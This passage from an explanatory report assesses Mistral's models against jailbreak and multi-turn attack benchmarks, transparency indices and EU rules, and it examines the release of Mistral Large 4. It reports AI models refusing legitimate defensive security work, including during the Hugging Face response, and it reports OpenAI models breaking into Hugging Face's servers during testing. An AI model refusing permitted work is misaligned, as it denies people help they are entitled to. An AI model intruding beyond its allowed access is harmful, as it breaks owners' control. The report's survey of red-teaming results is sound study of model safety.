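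The model Cisco tested was also old by then. It was the July 2024 version of Mistral Large 2, which Mistral had already updated in November 2024. Chang and colleagues attribute the model's results partly to Mistral's approach, noting that the model's documentation says it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Mistral had used nearly the same sentence about its first model in 2023.

Closed models, whose weights are private, can also fail to refuse reliably in long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports a similar test of 15 closed models, none of them from Mistral. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, with 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts and models were different, so these figures can't be ranked directly against Mistral Large 2's.

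#### The public leaderboard

Cisco launched a public leaderboard in March 2026. Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, reported that two Mistral models, Magistral Small 2509 and Ministral 3 14B, held the last two places. The bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Cohere, Qwen and xAI. Anthropic had eight of the top ten, and OpenAI had the other two.

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that half of a model's score comes from single prompts and half from conversations. Cisco adds no filters of its own because it wants to compare the models themselves. But it acknowledges that some cloud providers apply filters that customers can't turn off.

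Cisco now lists 12 Mistral models on the leaderboard, including Mistral Large 3, Pixtral Large and three sizes of Ministral 3, a line of small models. Mistral Large 3 was not in the last two places at launch, but Cisco may not have added it by then. The list doesn't include Mistral Large 4.

The leaderboard is more useful for judging a model's general resistance to misuse than for judging how it handles severe threats. Its conversations cover 96 categories, which range from biological weapons, nuclear threats and child sexual abuse to plagiarism, profanity and television piracy. If the 96 goals in the November study correspond to these categories, Cisco held only about five conversations with each model about biological weapons, and an unsafe answer about piracy counted as much as one about those weapons.

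### Scale AI's benchmark

Scale AI's own FORTRESS results include Mixtral 8x22B, an open Mistral model from 2024. Knight and colleagues measure how much harmful help an answer gives, not just whether the model refuses. For every prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained specific harmful help. Three language models answer these questions, and the risk score is the percentage to which at least two answer "yes". An answer with a majority "yes" on three of five questions scores 60.

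This method is more informative than an attack success rate because a vague answer scores lower than a detailed one. The questions are also meant to identify help beyond what is easily available elsewhere, but the score doesn't measure uplift.

| Model | Risk score, CBRN and explosives | Harmless requests refused, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 0.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 2.4% |
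| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 5.0% |

Mixtral did about as well as Qwen and several closed models, and clearly better than DeepSeek R1. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard adds a private set of prompts and covers all subjects. Mixtral scored 56.1 on it, between an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.9) and GPT-4.1 mini (59.2).

Mixtral's middling rank may make it look slightly safer than it is. Scale AI's red-teamers developed about four-fifths of the prompts by attacking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that prompts chosen this way can be unfairly hard on the models used to develop them, which did not include Mixtral. All the prompts were also adversarial, so the benchmark didn't test plain requests, where other tests found Mistral's models weaker than their competitors.

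The refusal figures bear on Mensch's earlier argument that safety training makes models less useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall risk score, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of harmless requests. Llama 3.1 405B's results are more encouraging, because its CBRN score was less than half of Mixtral's and it refused only 5.0% of harmless requests.

### Evidence on CBRN, child safety and Magistral

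The tests differ widely on how often Mistral's models answer plain CBRN requests. Enkrypt AI reports the highest rate, 89% for Mistral Small. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports much lower rates for a model it calls Mistral-Large, tested on 56 chemical and biological requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model complied with 26.8% of them in a condition labelled "Helpful" and 3.6% in each of two other conditions. The conditions probably reflect different instructions or training, so these three rates may not describe the model as Mistral supplies it.

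Bisconti and colleagues also included 100 plain prompts on weapons of mass destruction and explosives, but reported only a combined rate for all 25 models, which was 6.8%, or about 170 unsafe answers. If all 170 came from the three Mistral models, their average failure rate would be 57%, the highest possible. If they gave a third of the unsafe answers, as they did overall, their average was about 18%.

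Enkrypt AI's 89% is probably higher than the rates in the other tests because its prompts were more indirect or its raters stricter. The model version may also have mattered, but the Rome team found similar overall rates for three Mistral models, which makes a large effect less likely. The 89% therefore doesn't mean that a Mistral model will answer nine in ten questions about weapons regardless of how they are asked.

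The later tests provide much less evidence on child safety. Bisconti and colleagues used 100 prompts on child sexual exploitation and again published only combined rates, 6.3% for plain prompts and 37.0% after rewriting. By the same reasoning, the three Mistral models averaged at most 52% on the plain prompts, and more likely about 17%. Kumar and colleagues and Scale AI didn't test the subject. Enkrypt AI's Pixtral report remains the main source of CSEM figures for individual Mistral models, and its most serious finding can't be checked against the later tests.

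The evidence on Magistral consists of the two tests from Rome, which used Magistral Medium, and Magistral Small's place on Cisco's leaderboard. These results suggest that the Magistral models refused harmful requests less reliably than most rivals. They don't establish that the models are especially likely to produce CBRN or child-exploitation content, because neither Rome paper gives Magistral's rates for those categories and Ortiz reports only Magistral Small's rank.

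Magistral Medium can reason about a request before answering, but it did not refuse more reliably than Mistral's other models. It did slightly worse than Mistral Large 2.1 on plain prompts, and after the prompts were rewritten it had the highest rate of hazardous outputs of all 25 models. In contrast, Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 points. Reasoning may only help if the developer also trains the model to use it for judging requests.

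### Where the testers agree

The testers used different prompts, graders and scoring systems, so their percentages can't be averaged. Mistral's rank within each test is a better basis for comparison. First place in this table means the most unsafe answers or the highest risk score.

| Test | Mistral models | Rank on plain requests | Rank under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Mistral Small | 1st of 10 | 1st of 10 |
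| Bisconti and colleagues | Magistral Medium, Small 3.2, Large 2.1 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 25 | 1st, 9th and 4th of 25 |
| *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* | Magistral Medium, Small 3.2, Large 2.1 | Not tested | 11th, joint 12th and 5th of 26 |
| Chang and colleagues | Large 2 | Not tested separately | 1st of 8 |
| Knight and colleagues, CBRN and explosives | Mixtral 8x22B | Not tested | Joint 2nd of 5 open models |

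The findings are most consistent for plain requests. Enkrypt AI sells protection against unsafe models and the Rome team was promoting a jailbreak, but both found that Mistral's models refused least. They used different prompts on different subjects, and the Rome team found the problem in a small model, a large one and a reasoning model, so a single bad release or an unusual set of prompts is unlikely to explain the results.

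The testers agree less about jailbreaks. The two companies that sell protection ranked Mistral worst, while the Rome team and Scale AI found Qwen, Llama, Google or DeepSeek models that did as badly or worse. Commercial interest might explain some of this difference, but so might the choice of models to compare. The ten models Enkrypt AI tested included none from DeepSeek, Qwen or Google, whose models ranked closest to Mistral's at the bottom of the other tests.

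In every test that included Anthropic's models, at least one of them did much better than Mistral's. Filters on Anthropic's servers could account for part of that gap. The Rome team and Cisco also found OpenAI's gpt-oss models far more likely to refuse than Mistral's. Filters are a less convincing explanation for that difference, because anyone can run the gpt-oss models without OpenAI's filters, although the services that host them may add their own. This suggests that much of the difference comes from training.

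## What Mistral has published about dangerous capabilities, December 2025 to December 2026

Outsiders can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but few have the resources to measure how much its answers would help someone build a weapon. The developer is better placed to do that because it has the model first and can run it without filters. Mistral has published very little about such testing. It reported how often its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, refuses malicious hacking requests, but it doesn't appear to have published any results on CBRN weapons or child sexual exploitation.

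### What the transparency index looked for

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose. The December 2025 edition assessed Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral had released that May without publishing the weights. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* has 12 items on risks, safeguards and release decisions, each scored zero or one. Mistral earned one of the 12 points, for describing how it protects model weights from theft.

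Six of the items it missed bear directly on dangerous capabilities.

| Item | What earns the point | Does admitting there was none also earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | A complete list of the risks considered during development | No |
| Risk evaluation | Measured results for most of those risks, published with the model | No |
| Outside evaluation before release | Who the evaluators were, on what terms, and any payments | Yes |
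| Contracted evaluators | How many people or organizations the developer hired to assess risks | Yes |
| Mitigation results | Risk results before and after safety training | Yes |
| Risk thresholds | Which harms count, how the developer scores them, and what would block or delay a release | Yes |

CRFM's sample answers show that these points are fairly easy to earn. The sample for risk evaluation gives attack success rates on HarmBench, including 12% for designing biological weapons. The sample for mitigation results adds the rate before safety training, 62%. A developer could earn the risk evaluation point by running a public benchmark and publishing the results, without an uplift study like Amazon's.

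Mistral could also have earned four of the six points by stating that it had nothing to report. Its zeros therefore reflect a lack of disclosure and don't show that it ran no tests. Mistral told Thorn that in the year to April 2025 it had checked every newly hosted model for its ability to produce CSEM, but those results don't appear to be public either.

CRFM gave Mistral no credit for the categories in its moderation service, because they describe what a filter can detect rather than which risks Mistral considered while developing the model. It also gave no credit for Mistral's pledge to test for child exploitation, which names a risk but no particular safeguard. Mistral earned points elsewhere for publishing its terms of use and for offering developers a "safe mode", which adds a cautionary prompt similar to the 2023 guardrail prompt.

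Mistral published more about what Medium 3 did well. It released the model with 14 scores on tests of coding, mathematics and other abilities, which earned the company the point for evaluating capabilities.

Three more of Mistral's points came from a ban on outside testing. The index gives credit for a clear position on bug bounties, flaw reporting and legal protection for researchers, even if the position is that the company offers none. Mistral earned all three points because its terms of service forbid customers to bypass its moderation or perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". A red-teamer who jailbreaks a model on Mistral's servers could therefore be breaking the terms. The ban weakens Mistral's argument that outsiders can audit its models. People can download the open-weight models and test them on their own computers, but Mistral never published the weights of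 Medium 3, and businesses that wanted to run it themselves had to contact the company.

### The missing safety framework

A safety framework would have answered several of the index's questions, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, listed Mistral in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among six signatories of the Seoul pledge without a published framework. The others were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

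Twelve companies had published one, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft but also much smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. Mistral's size therefore doesn't easily explain why it hadn't.

Outsiders can grade a company's safety commitments or track changes to them only if the company publishes its framework, though publishing one doesn't make its models safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, beginning in September 2023, so readers can see which commitments Anthropic has changed.

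Mistral doesn't appear to have published a framework since then. ConductAtlas (2026) captured the front page of Mistral's Legal Center in September 2026. The page lists terms of service, a usage policy, privacy documents and a licence notice, but no safety framework. The site also has a section on AI governance, so the list isn't conclusive.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, ranked Mistral last in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* and gave Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failing grades. The index takes transparency and safety frameworks into account, so Mistral's grade partly reflects the same missing documents and is weak evidence about how its models behave.

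The Seoul promise covers only frontier models, so it may not apply to most of Mistral's earlier ones. It is harder to argue that the promise doesn't cover Large 4 in cybersecurity, where a capable model could do serious damage. When Mistral announced Large 4, it said the model ranked among the top five in the world on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent measure of how well AI models find and fix software flaws.

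### What Mistral may have told the EU

Mistral may have run tests that it shared only with regulators. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers of general-purpose models can follow this voluntary code to comply with the AI Act.

The code's strictest commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions or multiplications). *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

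For such a model, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the company to write a framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a report on how it did so for that model. The company sends both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, but doesn't have to publish either in full. The chapter generally calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a risk. It lists four risks that every such company must examine: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Child sexual exploitation is not one of the four, so even a complete report might not cover it.

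Whether Large 4 crossed the threshold depends on how much text and other data Mistral trained it on. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for any one token, so the calculation should include only these active parameters. Mistral's preview announcement gives 49 billion:

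10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

Large 4 would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Stanciuc gives 52 billion active parameters for the released version, which lowers the figure to 32 trillion. The older Large 3 has 41 billion, according to Mistral (2025), and would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral doesn't disclose how much data it uses. CRFM quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

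Mistral's hardware offers another way to estimate the total. The company trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format often used for training. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, together they would perform 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the 10^25 threshold in about 30 days. At 20%, they would need two months. Mistral hasn't said how long the training took, but a flagship of this size could easily take that long, so Large 4 probably crossed the threshold.

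Mistral's own labels don't settle whether its models pose systemic risk. Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. It gives the same label to three Medium models and, on its *Leanstral* page, to Small 4. That page also labels a model built for one purpose a "Specialized Model", so the labels may only separate general models from specialized ones. Mistral doesn't appear to have published a classification for Large 4.

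If Large 4 is above the threshold, the AI Office should have a report on it that covers CBRN weapons, and Mistral may have run the tests without publishing the results. If it is below, the code requires no such report and may not require ordinary documentation either, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption for free, open-source models without systemic risk.

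A confidential report would help the regulator but not a business deciding whether to download the model. That business has the most use for the results, and any safeguards on Mistral's servers wouldn't protect it.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched Large 4 on October 6, 2026, as a preview on its own servers, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It said that in the meantime it was red teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These testers had a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

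This order was sensible because Mistral could still change the model or delay the release if the testers found something serious, and because a version with less moderation was closer to what an attacker would download. The approach was also more cautious than in 2023, when Mistral released its first model with no mention of safety testing.

The testing period lasted only 23 days, however, ending when Mistral released the weights on October 29. During that time Mistral continued training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training favors whatever works. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested it in the first week therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. Mistral hasn't said whether the outside testers also examined the final version.

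Mistral hasn't published what they found, either. In announcing the weights, it describes working with security vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". It also quotes Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, on how well the model found flaws in source code. These tests measure the model's usefulness, which is different from red teaming. Stanciuc reported that early testers, whom Mistral described only as governments and enterprises, had wanted more control over how long the model thinks. They may also have reported dangerous answers, but the public record contains only endorsements and a feature request.

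| Subject | What Mistral published about Large 4 |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | No apparent results |
| Child sexual exploitation | No apparent results |
| Malicious hacking requests | Refused 96.6% on average |
| Finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws | 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index |
| Exercises from security competitions | Preview solved 93% of 40 |
| Outside red teaming | The kinds of tester, but no findings |

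Mistral doesn't appear to have published a technical report or a model card with safety results for Large 4. LeMagIT judged in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws. It also reported that the security company Orange Cyberdefense planned to test the model in depth. Those tests would come after the release, when Mistral could no longer recall the weights.

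Mistral also published little documentation for Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper or preprint for the model and described its model card as mainly about how to run it. However, the link in the Index's entry leads to a model from another company, MiniMax, so the Index may have described the wrong card.

The lack of child-safety results is notable because Mistral's 2024 pledge covers all of its own models that it hosts, including Large 4. Mistral commits to assessing these models for their potential to produce CSAM or CSEM "via red teaming or phased deployment", so it could arguably count a gradual release as an assessment. It had also promised a child-safety section in its model cards, which would be the obvious place to report any results.

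Mistral published much more about hacking, but mostly as a selling point. The model solved 93% of the competition exercises, or about 37 of 40, using skills that are as useful for breaking into systems as for defending them. Without a safety framework, which would have specified how much of this ability was too much to release, readers can't tell whether any score would have led Mistral to keep the weights private.

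### How much the 96.6% shows

The refusal rate is the most useful safety figure Mistral published for Large 4. It is an average over the hacking-related prompts in three public benchmarks: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools over several steps. Mistral compared Large 4 with other open models.

| Model | Malicious hacking requests refused |
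|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

A refusal rate of 96.6% is equivalent to an attack success rate of about 3.4%. The Rome team had found that three earlier Mistral models gave unsafe answers to about 22% of plain harmful prompts on a range of subjects. The two tests used different prompts, but the new result suggests that Mistral has trained Large 4 to refuse at least some kinds of request much more reliably.

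The gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably real, but the gaps among the top three rows may not be. Mistral didn't give the number of prompts, and JailbreakBench has only 100 across ten subjects, so the hacking portion is small. If Mistral averaged the three benchmarks equally, one or two answers could account for the improvement since the preview.

All three benchmarks have also been public since 2024. A model trained on their prompts, deliberately or by accident, can score better on them than on new ones. Mistral's first model, with its guardrail prompt, did better in the company's own test than in outside ones. The announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks, which made the earlier models fail far more often in the Rome test.

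Mistral attributes the refusals to guardrails built into the model, so people who download Large 4 get the guardrails too, unless someone has trained them away. This is an improvement on a filter that applies only to Mistral's customers.

### Whether refusals hinder defenders

Mistral presents Large 4's willingness to do security work as a strength. In one test in the Artificial Analysis index, a model has to trigger a real security flaw in an open-source program and then fix it. The Large 4 preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, according to Mistral. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

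Mistral argues that fixing a flaw often starts with proving it is real. A security team that suspects a bug will try to trigger it, then change the code and check that the same attack fails. A model that refuses to help with the attack is therefore of little use in fixing the bug. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak the closed models anyway, so the refusals mostly obstruct honest users.

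*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's team was in a hurry to respond and tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but because of their guardrails, the models refused much of the work, even though the team was plainly acting in defense. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

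Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also told Nolan that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public. A month before the Hugging Face incident, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. A hospital or bank that relied on either model for security would have had to find a replacement.

The case for refusing starts from the same facts. A working reproduction of a flaw is also a large part of an attack, and it remains dangerous until everyone who uses the software has installed the patch. Antipov (2026) makes this point in his headline, *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, which describes Large 4 as a model for defense that people can use for attacks.

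Mistral says Large 4 can distinguish malicious requests from defensive ones, and reports that it refuses nearly all malicious requests while scoring well on defensive tasks. Both results are possible partly because the requests look different. Prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests usually make the bad purpose fairly obvious, whereas a request to reproduce and patch a bug looks legitimate. An attacker can request both the reproduction and the patch, then use only the reproduction. The model has only the wording to go on, and neither figure measures how often it would help someone who lied about their purpose.

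Developers can also check who a customer is and lift restrictions only for legitimate security teams. Mistral did this in October, when it gave vetted partners reduced moderation. However, a company under attack may not have time to apply. Organizations could get approval in advance, but the provider or a government could still withdraw it.

Stock's point about access also applies to attackers. Anthropic or OpenAI can close a criminal group's accounts if it discovers the group using its model, but Mistral can't do that to a group running Large 4 on the group's own machines. The argument about jailbreaks is also limited. Skilled attackers may well get past the closed models' guardrails, but scores near zero show that the guardrails stop straightforward requests, and less skilled attackers may not get any further.

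A better argument for Mistral is that attackers could already download similarly capable models. Stanciuc reports that the released version of Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, apparently the test on which the preview scored 82%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also scored 79%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76%. On the whole index, both Chinese models beat Large 4, with 56% and 57% to its 51%. This undercuts Stock's description of Large 4 as the best open model for cybersecurity, but if attackers already had equally capable models, Large 4 gave them little uplift on tasks like these.

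Other developers of open models can make the same argument about Large 4, so the argument can justify each new release without anyone considering how much ability has become available overall. The argument also depends on published measurements, which exist for hacking because companies want to advertise how well their models do security work. Companies don't advertise how well their models explain nerve agents, so a similar comparison for CBRN weapons will exist only if developers or governments decide to publish one.

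The argument about defenders is also much weaker outside cybersecurity. Security teams attack their own systems to find out what to fix, and a software patch can reach users within days. There is no comparable quick fix for people exposed to a weapon, and most businesses have no need for weapon instructions. Some biodefense and chemical-safety specialists do, but they are few enough that a developer could vet them. Protecting children doesn't require a general-purpose model that will write sexual text about them. Mistral could keep its position on security work and still train Large 4 to refuse nearly all CBRN and CSEM requests. It may have done so, but the 96.6% figure covers only hacking.
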